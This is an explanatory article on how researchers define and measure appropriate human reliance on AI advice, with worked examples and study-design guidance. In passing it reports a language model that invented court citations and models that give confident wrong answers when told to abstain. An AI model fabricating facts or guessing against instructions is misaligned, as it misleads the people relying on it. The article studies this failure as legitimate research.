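# Appropriate reliance on AI advice: how to define it, measure it and decide who should supply an idea

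## What it means to rely on AI advice

People now consult AI systems on many decisions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether to grant a loan, which precedents support a legal argument and how a story should end. AI advice is any output of an AI system that a person may accept, change or reject before deciding or submitting something. Reliance is the observable act of using that advice. Researchers study when reliance serves the person well, drawing on psychology, human-computer interaction and older engineering work on automation.

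*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 court case in which lawyers submitted a brief citing six decisions that did not exist. A large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to written requests, had made them up without the lawyers knowing. Looking up the decisions would have exposed the error. But a lawyer who responded by never using such software would also lose whatever sound help it offers.

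For a long time, researchers mostly asked how to get people to accept more AI advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give several reasons for dropping that aim. AI systems now work on harder tasks and make more errors, including more serious ones. For example, a physician who would have found a cancer unaided may miss it because the software's advice was wrong. The interests behind the advice have also changed. A bank that pays its advisors a bonus for selling certain products gains little from customers who can tell good advice from bad, but people who commission an AI advisor for their own decisions want to be able to tell the difference. Finally, someone who accepts all the advice can never do better than the AI alone, even where they know things the AI's answer leaves out.

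### The judge and the advisor

Psychologists were using the judge-advisor system to study advice well before the advisor was a machine. In this framework, which goes back to work by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley in the 1990s, the "judge" makes the final decision and the "advisor" supplies the advice. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will offend again. A courtroom judge first studies the case and forms an assessment, called the initial decision. The judge then sees the program's estimate and makes a final decision, which may keep the first assessment or depart from it.

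The initial decision is needed to tell whether the advice changed the person's mind. If a judge rates a defendant as high-risk and COMPAS gives the same rating, nobody can tell whether the judge followed the program or would have reached that rating anyway, unless there is a record of what the judge thought beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led a competent person to abandon a right answer or the person would have got it wrong alone.

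Ordinary work often lacks this first step. A lawyer who asks a language model for precedents may have no list of her own to compare with the model's. The three steps are therefore better understood as a way to observe reliance than as a description of how people usually take advice.

### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

Reliance is something a person does, while trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. This distinction owes much to a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See, which Schemmer and colleagues and Eckhardt and colleagues both build on. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an advisor will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something.

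People can rely on advice without trusting its source. A judge may distrust COMPAS after a bad experience and still base a sentence on its estimate, because no alternative is available or because using the program lets the judge share the responsibility. Someone can also reject a piece of advice without losing trust in the person who gave it. For example, a client who has trusted her bank advisor for years may turn down one recommendation because it doesn't suit her plans.

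Older research often did not distinguish trust from reliance. In 1995 the psychologist Christopher Wickens defined a pilot's trust in cockpit automation as the extent to which the pilot both believes that it will work reliably and behaves as if it will. Many philosophers argue that nobody can trust an inanimate object. If they are right, most of what computer scientists write about trust in AI is about reliance. Either way, a questionnaire about trust does not measure how often people follow the advice, because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people also rely on a system to save time, to lighten their workload or to find out what it can do. For example, a tired physician may follow advice from software that she would rate as untrustworthy.

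### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means using AI advice where one's own judgement would have served better. The physician who drops a correct diagnosis of cancer because of the software's advice over-relies on it, and so does a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole that she had the knowledge to spot. Under-reliance is the reverse failure: rejecting advice that would have served better than one's own judgement, as when a physician waves away a correct warning. In research on automation the corresponding terms are misuse and disuse, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out in 1997. (How to turn these plain meanings into formal definitions is a matter of dispute, mostly over whether to judge single cases or a whole run of them.)

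Over-reliance and under-reliance have different causes. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, over-reliance is typically unintended and happens because people fail to check the advice, not because they set out to hand over responsibility. Under-reliance may come from an inflated view of one's own ability, from discomfort with machines, or from having seen the system err. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named people's reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion". This reluctance can lead people to ignore accurate recommendations. Over-reliance is also easier to notice. An opposing lawyer can discover that six cited court decisions were invented, but good advice that a physician ignored will seldom appear in a report of AI incidents. Collections of such incidents are therefore a poor guide to which failure is more common.

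Avoiding both is worthwhile because it can lead to complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. This standard is demanding, because a person can improve greatly with an AI's help and still fall short of it by doing worse than the AI alone.

### Errors with and without a pattern

Whether a person could reach that standard depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Drawing on Talone's 2019 robotics study, Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could identify, from random errors, which don't.

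Take an AI that is right in 80% of cases and a person who is right in 70%, and suppose that nothing about a case hints at who is right. If the person goes by her own answer in a share *q* of the cases and by the AI's in the rest, the share she can expect to get right is

(1 − *q*) × 80% + *q* × 70%.

This falls steadily from 80% to 70% as *q* rises. No mixture does better than following the AI every time, and if the two accuracies were swapped, she should never follow it. The best policy is to follow whichever party is more accurate on average, and thinking carefully about individual cases gains nothing. Schemmer and colleagues give an example with a wider gap, taken from a 2008 paper by Wang and colleagues, in which automation is 99% reliable and the human 50%, so always relying on the automation is appropriate.

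Now suppose the errors follow a pattern. Of 100 X-rays, 75 are sharp and 25 are blurred. The AI reads 72 of the sharp ones and 8 of the blurred ones correctly, while the person reads 50 and 20 correctly. Their totals are still 80 and 70. But a person who follows the AI on sharp images and her own judgement on blurred ones gets 72 + 20 = 92 right. In this example, deciding case by case whether to follow the AI works better than always following it or always ignoring it.

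A pattern in the AI's errors helps only a person who can recognise it. Errors that an experienced radiologist would expect may look random to a student, so the best policy can differ between two people using the same software. The simple rule for random errors holds only if the person's own errors also have no pattern. If the AI is right 80% of the time on every kind of image, but the radiologist is right 95% of the time on wrist fractures and knows it, she should trust her own reading of wrists. The best policy therefore depends on whether she can observe anything that indicates which of the two is more likely to be right in the case before her.

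### How often current models guess

Figures from autumn 2026 suggest that better models won't remove the need to judge when to rely on AI advice, at least on questions of fact. They come from a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if confident, since giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

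The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses anyway. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, whether its answer was wrong, partly correct or missing. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

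| Model (developer) | Published | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |

The guessing rate counts wrong answers only among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42% and comes to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 has an overall score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a guessing rate of 50%, that implies roughly 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions.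 Claude Opus 5.5 supplies more correct facts, but about one in five of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon (leaving partly correct answers aside). Which model is the better advisor depends on whether the person can catch the wrong answers.

It is hard to tell by reading an answer alone whether to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. When a model declines to answer, the person learns to look the question up elsewhere. A model with a low guessing rate therefore makes fewer errors and also signals many of the cases in which it lacks the knowledge to answer, which helps people decide case by case whether to rely on it.

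The rate also does not fall with every release. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its question set, removing questions that were public or had become too easy and adding new ones, so small differences between figures from before and after the revision mean little. On the revised questions, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, and in November the rate for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 59%. Someone who had learned from experience how far to rely on GPT-6 Astra's facts would have had to adjust when the new model came out.

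A model's record in one field is also a weak guide to its performance in another. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test first appeared, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but users still have to account for uneven performance across fields. These numbers should not be read as error rates for everyday use, because the questions are hard by design and a model with access to a search engine can look up much of what it would otherwise guess.

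### When advice has no right answer

AI advice also includes creative suggestions, such as a plot twist, slogan or melody. For example, a novelist with an ending in mind might ask a language model for alternatives, then keep her own, take one of the model's or write a third that borrows from both. This follows the steps of the judge-advisor system, in which a person makes an initial decision, receives advice and then makes a final decision. The novelist can also rely on the advice too much, by giving up a strong ending for a blander one, or too little, by dismissing a suggestion that would have improved the book.

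It is hard to say when she has done so. Research on over-reliance developed in fields such as medicine and programming, where researchers can compare an answer with an outcome or a technical standard. Creative decisions, like ethical judgements and choices about how to live, have no such benchmark. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance in these areas is harder to detect and may matter more, because uncritical agreement with a model can shape a person's identity and autonomy. An ending may be original but unsuited to the book, or fit the book well but resemble many others, and two good editors may disagree about which fault is worse. The novelist may also take a single image from a page of suggestions and discard the rest, which is neither accepting nor rejecting the advice. We can say that her own judgement "would have served better" only after deciding what the ending was supposed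 to achieve, and for whom.

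## Choosing a definition of appropriate reliance

Even when a question has a right answer, saying that a person's own judgement "would have served better" can mean either that it turned out to be right or that it was more likely to be right given what the person could know at the time. Researchers also disagree about how to treat cases where the AI only confirms what the person already thought. The same behaviour can therefore count as appropriate in one study and as over-reliance in another.

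### Eight combinations and three views

In a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the initial decision, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares how researchers label these combinations. Of the 22 studies it reviews, ten take what it calls the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

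| Initial decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
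| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |

Under the traditional view, people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice, regardless of their initial decision. With only two possible answers, doing this is the same as making the right final decision, so the label is "appropriate" only in the four rows that end in a right decision.

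A person can therefore score well by following a good AI blindly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI that was right in 75% of cases, so someone who accepted all its advice would have scored 75% on the traditional measure of appropriate reliance. Participants who saw only the AI's overall advice scored 61.8%, while those who also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input scored 66.9%. But the extra information did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Their score was higher because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right.

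The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who count only the four rows in which the person and the AI initially disagree. They leave out cases of initial agreement because these seldom show whether the advice had any effect, as with the judge and COMPAS. If both start out wrong and the person ends up right, they see this as collaboration more than reliance. They compute two scores from the remaining rows, one for adopting correct advice after a wrong first answer and one for resisting wrong advice after a correct first answer.

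*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues), has an example that shows the problem with measuring reliance by agreement. The AI gives right advice in ten cases and wrong advice in ten others, and the person is right in ten of the twenty before seeing any advice. If eight of the person's right answers fall in cases where the AI is also right, someone who never looks at the advice will seem to accept right advice eight times out of ten.

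People often agree with an AI's answer before they see it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed a study in which 274 specialists and trainees judged short endoscopy videos before and after seeing a simulated AI's output. Their final decisions matched the AI's in 81% of cases, but only 7% of the AI's recommendations led anyone to switch to its answer, so most of the agreement existed before the advice.

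A definition that leaves out agreement, though, misses the harm an AI can do by agreeing. A physician who doubted her mistaken diagnosis might have ordered another test if the software had not backed her up. The dominance view includes such cases. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, start from the influence that an AI system can exert on human judgement, which they call technological dominance. This influence is harmful when people follow wrong advice (automation bias) and helpful when they follow right advice (algorithm appreciation).

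The dominance view's labels are easy to misread. It uses "over-reliance" to mean replacing one's own answer with the AI's, whether or not that helps. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's correct one therefore shows "beneficial over-reliance", which is a contradiction if over-reliance has its ordinary meaning.

In their newer version of the dominance view, Campagner and colleagues use changes in confidence to decide which cases of agreement count as appropriate reliance. A case counts if the person and the AI are both right and the person becomes more confident. It also counts if both are wrong and the person keeps the wrong answer but becomes less confident, since the person has at least begun to doubt it. This definition captures effects that the appropriateness view misses, but it can penalise people who need no help. In one of their studies, 12 radiologists rated their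 confidence in reading knee scans from 1 to 6. A radiologist who is right and starts at 6 cannot become more confident when the AI agrees, so the case adds nothing to her score. This may partly explain why the group's appropriate reliance was only 28%, even though the radiologists were right 79% of the time without advice.

### Doing better than the person and the AI alone

Labels for single cases do not settle how often a person must get it right before we can call their reliance appropriate overall. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues set the bar at chance: a person must adopt right advice and resist wrong advice more often than someone who decides at random. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues replaced this with a test of complementary performance. Reliance is appropriate if

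P(person with AI) > max(P(person alone), P(AI alone)),

where P is performance, such as the share of right answers, and max is the larger of the two values in brackets. If the person with the AI only equals the better of the two, reliance is not appropriate.

The two tests can produce opposite results. Suppose again that an AI reads 80 of 100 X-rays correctly and a person working alone reads 70 correctly. Both are right on 55 images, only the AI on 25, only the person on 15 and neither on 5. Suppose also that three people fit this description and never change an answer that the AI has confirmed.

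| | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted | Final score | Beats chance on both? | Beats person and AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 of 25 | 9 of 15 | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 14 of 25 | 9 of 15 | 78 | Yes | No |
| Cara | 24 of 25 | 3 of 15 | 82 | No | Yes |

Ben tells good advice from bad slightly better than chance, but he would have scored 80 by accepting all of it. Cara accepts most of the wrong advice but still scores higher than the AI, because she rejects its advice only four times and is right three of those times.

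In general, a person with AI advice outperforms the AI alone only if she keeps more right answers than wrong ones when the two disagree. To outperform herself working alone, she must switch from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. The formula that Schemmer and colleagues derive for complementary performance covers only the comparison with the AI. A person who is more accurate than the AI and ignores its advice would satisfy the formula but score the same as she does alone, so researchers who use the definition should check both comparisons.

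A more serious problem arises when the person knows nothing that the AI lacks. Imagine a trainee who sees the same images as the AI, reads them less well and has no clue to when the software is wrong. As with random errors, her best policy is to accept all of the advice, which gives her exactly the AI's score. But the definition requires a score above the AI's, so nothing she could do would qualify. (She might beat the AI over a short run of cases by luck, which would be a poor reason to call her reliance appropriate.)

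Something close to this happened in a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, who asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether hotel reviews were genuine. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the AI consistently outperformed the participants. Even an ideal choice between their answers and the AI's would have improved only marginally on the AI alone. Participants in such a study will almost certainly fail the test of complementary performance, and we can learn little from their failure about how well they used the advice.

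In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues also used hotel reviews, choosing ones on which the AI was right only half the time. Some of the 200 participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. When participants' first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they adopted the advice 39% of the time with highlighting and 30% without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The two groups resisted wrong advice about equally often. But the advice did not make either group significantly more accurate, so by the definition neither relied on it appropriately. A yes-or-no test misses a partial improvement like this one, which is a good reason to report the two underlying scores as well.

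### Judging by outcome or by information

All these definitions depend on who turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023) object in *In Search of Verifiability* that a sound decision can turn out badly, so judging by outcomes confuses bad luck with bad judgement. Suppose a physician knows that a program is right nine times in ten and that she is right seven times in ten, and nothing about the current case suggests which of them is right. Following the program is sound policy. Yet in the one case in ten where the program is wrong, a researcher will score her as over-relying, although she had no reason to act differently.

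In an example from Fok and Weld, two people apply for bank loans with identical details, and the AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, the loan officer was right to rely on the AI for the first application and wrong to rely on it for the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld call this definition "outcome-graded". They prefer a "strategy-graded" one, under which people should rely on the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would.

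What people can expect depends on what they know. Track records alone show only whether to follow the AI or their own judgment every time, but the details of a case can show when to make an exception. Fok and Weld mention photographers who usually leave the exposure to the camera but set it themselves in snow, because they know the automatic setting gets it wrong there. The content of the advice can help too. If a program seldom raises false alarms but often misses tumours, a radiologist can accept its positive findings and concentrate on checking the negative ones.

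Guo and colleagues add that outcome-based labels don't distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. Following the AI reduces average performance only a little when the AI was slightly less likely than the person to be right, and much more when the person was almost certainly right, but each case counts as one instance of over-reliance.

### A paradox in counting errors

Outcome-based labels can also contradict each other. Guo and colleagues point to experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests under-reliance, since the participants would have done better by accepting all the advice. But when researchers sorted the errors, they found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is traditionally called over-reliance.

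The X-ray numbers show how both can be true. Suppose a fourth person, Dev, adopts 22 of the 25 pieces of right advice that contradict him and resists only 2 of the 15 wrong ones. He scores 55 + 22 + 2 = 79, one less than the AI. Of his 21 errors, 3 come from rejecting right advice. In the other 18 he ended up with the AI's wrong answer, 13 times because he abandoned a right answer and 5 times because he and the AI were both wrong from the start. Under the traditional view, his main problem is over-reliance, and a designer might try to make him more sceptical. But if Dev had accepted all the AI's advice, his score would have risen to 80, and all 20 of his errors would have counted as over-reliance.

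So we cannot tell from the number of errors of each kind whether Dev should rely on the AI more or less. When an AI is usually right, anyone who sensibly follows it will make most of their errors by accepting wrong advice. Making Dev more sceptical helps only if he can tell which advice to doubt. Otherwise, he will reject more right advice than wrong.

Guo and colleagues instead define appropriate reliance as what a rational decision-maker with the same information would do. This imaginary decision-maker sees the case, the person's initial decision and the AI's advice, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in such cases, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. People over-rely if they choose the AI's answer in a larger share of disagreements than the rational decision-maker would, and under-rely if they choose it in a smaller share. A person who matches this share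 may still follow the AI in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues treat as a separate failure.

This removes the difficulties with the physician and the trainee. The physician who follows the better program acts as the rational decision-maker would, even in the tenth case. The trainee who accepts everything also relies appropriately, although she adds nothing to the AI's performance.

Campagner and colleagues object that this standard covers only the adoption of right advice and leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The objection is only partly fair, because the standard includes rejection: a rational decision-maker rejects advice whenever their own answer is more likely to be right. But the share of disagreements in which someone follows the AI does not show which advice they rejected, so researchers cannot use this measure alone.

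A better objection is that real participants often lack "the same information" as the rational decision-maker, who knows how accurate the person and the AI are on each kind of case. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was. Comparing them with someone who knew would show how much they could have gained from better knowledge of the AI, but it would not show that they reasoned badly. The standard also assumes that the person must choose between two existing answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly when the answer is a number, because someone who estimates 40 and hears 60 may sensibly settle on 50.

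### Standards other than accuracy

Sometimes other things matter besides accuracy. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A hospital may therefore want a physician to check an AI's findings even if the AI is more accurate than she is. Approving everything might give the most accurate results, but if she does so without reading the findings, the patient is in much the same position as if no physician had been involved.

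There is evidence that such checks can fail. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* (2024) cites a study of oncologists who read mammograms with computer support. When the computer missed an irregularity, a significant number failed to act on it. When an image was ambiguous, some took the lack of a computer flag as a reason not to call the patient back. The article also describes "selective adherence", in which officials follow an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype and ignore it otherwise. Two officials could be equally accurate even if only one treated people fairly in this respect, so no measure of accuracy would show the difference.

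Guo and colleagues' standard can account for some of these concerns because researchers choose the payoffs. For example, they can penalise a missed tumour more heavily than an unnecessary second examination. A duty to examine the case is harder to include, since a decision-maker who approves everything unread may receive the same payoff as one who looks carefully and then agrees. Schemmer and colleagues' two scores are more useful here. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that the required level of each score can depend on legal and ethical aims as well as on performance. A hospital could require its physicians to resist at least nine in ten pieces of wrong advice on cases they had first judged correctly, and accept that they will also reject some correct advice.

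### Matching the definition to the purpose

Complementary performance is the natural test for a hospital deciding whether to pair its radiologists with an AI. If the pair doesn't outperform both the AI alone and the radiologists alone, the hospital needs another reason to pair them, such as a duty of oversight. The test is a poor way to judge individual radiologists, because it may be impossible for any of them to pass.

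Researchers who want to know whether a new interface changes how people use advice should use the appropriateness view, which looks at disagreements. The dominance view is worth the extra work when agreement itself may do harm, for instance when a second opinion is supposed to be independent. The traditional view gives the weakest evidence of reliance, but it is sometimes the only option. A company whose records contain only the AI's advice and the final decisions can still find out how often those decisions matched wrong advice, as long as it does not assume that the advice caused all of those errors.

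We need the standard based on information to judge whether a person should rely on the AI more or less, and to review a single decision that went wrong. Before blaming a physician who followed bad advice, a review board should ask what she could have known about the case and the software, and whether following the advice was reasonable given that information.

Researchers have to choose a definition before they collect data, because each one requires different data. The appropriateness and dominance views require participants' initial decisions, and Campagner and colleagues' version requires confidence ratings. Estimating what a rational decision-maker would have done requires enough cases to work out when the person is more likely to be right and when the AI is.

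## Running a study and computing the scores

To measure whether people rely appropriately on an AI, researchers need cases in which the person and the AI disagree, a record of which was right, and evidence of what the person would have answered alone. They must also decide when participants see the advice, how often it is wrong, whether it comes from a real model, who takes part and what they earn. These decisions determine which scores the researchers can compute, and most also change how participants behave.

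### Before the advice or alongside it

A sequential study follows the steps of the judge-advisor system, so participants answer each case before and after they see the advice. In a concurrent study, they see the case and the advice together and answer once. This is closer to the way much software works, but it leaves no initial decision to compare with the final one. Researchers can add a group that works without the AI and compare the two groups to measure the average effect of the advice, but they can't tell which answers it changed.

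The order also affects the answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a first diagnosis.

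When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, against 65% for those who answered before seeing them. After seeing the advice, the second group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91% and 90%, and both did worse than the AI's 94%. On findings that experts seldom dispute, the group that saw the flags from the start was slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

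*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on legal judgements. In both, participants who judged a case before seeing an incorrect AI assessment came closer to what the testimonies indicated than those who saw the assessment first. When the assessment was correct, seeing it first seemed to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, which had more participants and trials.

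A sequential study may therefore underestimate how much people rely on advice that appears alongside the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and that this could explain why their participants adopted so little correct advice. Answering first is also a form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept advice, so it may reduce the over-reliance that researchers are using it to measure.

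Asking for a second answer also gives participants a chance to reconsider the question on their own. In a yes-or-no task, a participant who changes her answer on reflection will seem to have followed the AI whenever it disagreed with her first answer. A comparison group that answers twice without advice would show how often people change their answers on reflection alone.

Researchers can study reliance without asking participants for a first answer. Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just above and just below the 60% confidence threshold at which the AI flagged them. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings with a confidence of 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those between 55% and 59%. Findings so close in confidence should be present about equally often, so the flag probably explains most of the difference. (Among radiologists who answered before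 seeing the output, the figures were 40% and 25%.) This method only works near the threshold and provides little information about cases where the AI is very confident. Schemmer and colleagues suggest using answers from people who worked without AI to predict what a participant would have said. That avoids changing the task, but replaces the participant's actual first answer with an estimate.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a third arrangement, in which advice appears after the first decision and only if it contradicts that decision. This spares people from reading advice that confirms their answer. But participants who know the rule can infer from the absence of advice that the AI agrees, so it can still influence them.

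### How often the AI should be wrong

In a short study, a good AI makes too few errors to measure how well each participant resists wrong advice. If the AI is right in 86% of cases and a participant judges 16 of them, she can expect to see wrong advice about twice. If she is right 55% of the time on her own, she will have first judged only about one of those two cases correctly, so her whole score for resisting wrong advice would depend on a single answer.

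Researchers often deal with this by selecting cases so that the AI is wrong more often than usual, for example in half of them. Participants who notice how often it errs have good reason to ignore it, and their behaviour may not carry over to software that errs once in seven cases. Selecting cases also makes it hard to tell participants how accurate the AI is, because the model's overall accuracy of 86% would be false for the cases they see. Giving no figure, as Schemmer and colleagues did, avoids a false statement but leaves participants with little basis for deciding how far to rely on the AI.

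Researchers can also write the advice themselves and present it as the output of an AI. This lets them control which cases it gets wrong and test an AI that nobody has built yet. But the errors then follow whatever pattern the researchers had in mind, or none at all, and participants can learn to spot bad advice only if its errors follow a pattern. Researchers can instead sample from a real model's output, which keeps the kinds of mistakes the model makes while changing how often they appear. The selection can still change the mix of cases in ways that matter, as a study of disease diagnosis described below shows.

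### Participants and their pay

It is easy to recruit several hundred people online, but most of them have no professional knowledge of the task. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong AI advice. A study of novices may therefore overestimate over-reliance among a hospital's radiologists.

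Studies of professionals usually have fewer participants, although each person can supply many answers. The 19 radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study made about 25,000 judgements between them. A single unusually sceptical radiologist can shift the average of a group of eight, so the study is less informative than one with 25,000 separate people.

In a study, pay has to substitute for the consequences that a mistake would have at work. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, found a steep drop in performance when the AI was wrong, and suggests that participants may agree with the AI more readily when errors have no consequences for them. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of decision-making with AI that had recruited online workers. Of these, 47 combined a base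 payment with a bonus, and most of the others paid only a flat sum. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amounts, and only 12 of the papers discussed how pay might have affected the results. The few experiments that varied the incentives had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust in the model.

How a bonus works may matter as much as its size. In one study that Kaur and colleagues describe, participants earned $1 for finishing and another $5 if they got more than 65% of the answers right. If the AI in such a study is right 80% of the time, the easiest way to earn the bonus is to accept all of its advice. Paying for each correct answer creates a milder version of this problem because, as *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out, participants earn the same whether they work out the answer or copy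 it. The paper proposes bonuses that balance the rewards for these two strategies, including one whose amount depends on the AI's confidence.

If a sequential study pays only for the final answer, participants may rush the first one because they know help is coming. Careless first answers create extra cases in which the person starts out wrong and then adopts correct advice, which looks like good use of the AI. Paying for one answer drawn at random from all the first and final answers would give participants a reason to take both seriously.

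### Counting agreement, switches and shifts

The simplest score is the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. It can be computed without recording an initial decision, but it includes cases where the person already agreed with the AI before seeing its advice. The switch fraction leaves those cases out. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

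Both fractions measure how much people follow the AI, whether or not it is right. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from a panel of five AIs. On one task, the agreement fraction was 99% when the panel was unanimous and 53% when it was closely divided. The switch fraction was 88% and 30% in the same two cases. These results show strong pressure to conform, but not how many of the switches were mistakes.

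When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the AI says 50%, and she settles on 45%. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it fully. (The formula in Raees and Papangelis is upside down, which would give 1.33 here.)

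If the pathologist's first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers drop the case. If she starts at 30%, hears 50% and moves down to 20%, she gets a weight of 0.5 although she moved away from the advice. A small gap between the first estimate and the advice can also produce a large score. For example, someone who goes from 49% to 52% after hearing 50% scores 3.

A mean weight can also hide differences between people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts had a mean weight of 0.51. That mean could come from experts who all meet the AI halfway, or from a group in which half adopt its figure and half ignore it. The experts shifted towards the AI whether or not its figure would improve their estimate, so the weight alone does not measure appropriate reliance. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is the only one of these three measures that researchers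 can extend to answers on a continuous scale.

### RAIR and RSR in 100 cases

The two scores of the appropriateness view depend on whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice were right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that a person keeps when the AI is wrong.

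Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays. For each one, she says whether it shows a fracture, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. She never changes her answer when the AI agrees with it.

| Before the advice | Cases | After the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | She keeps all 55 answers | 55 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | She switches in 18 | 18 |
| Only the radiologist right | 10 | She keeps 7 answers | 7 |
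| Both wrong | 5 | She keeps all 5 answers | 0 |

The radiologist alone gets 55 + 10 = 65 right, and the AI alone gets 55 + 30 = 85. Together they get 80. Her RAIR is 18/30, or 60%, and her RSR is 7/10, or 70%.

Her final answer matches the AI's in 81 cases: the 60 where they agreed from the start, the 18 useful switches and the 3 harmful ones. The agreement fraction is therefore 81%. She switched in 21 of the 40 disagreements, so the switch fraction is 52.5%.

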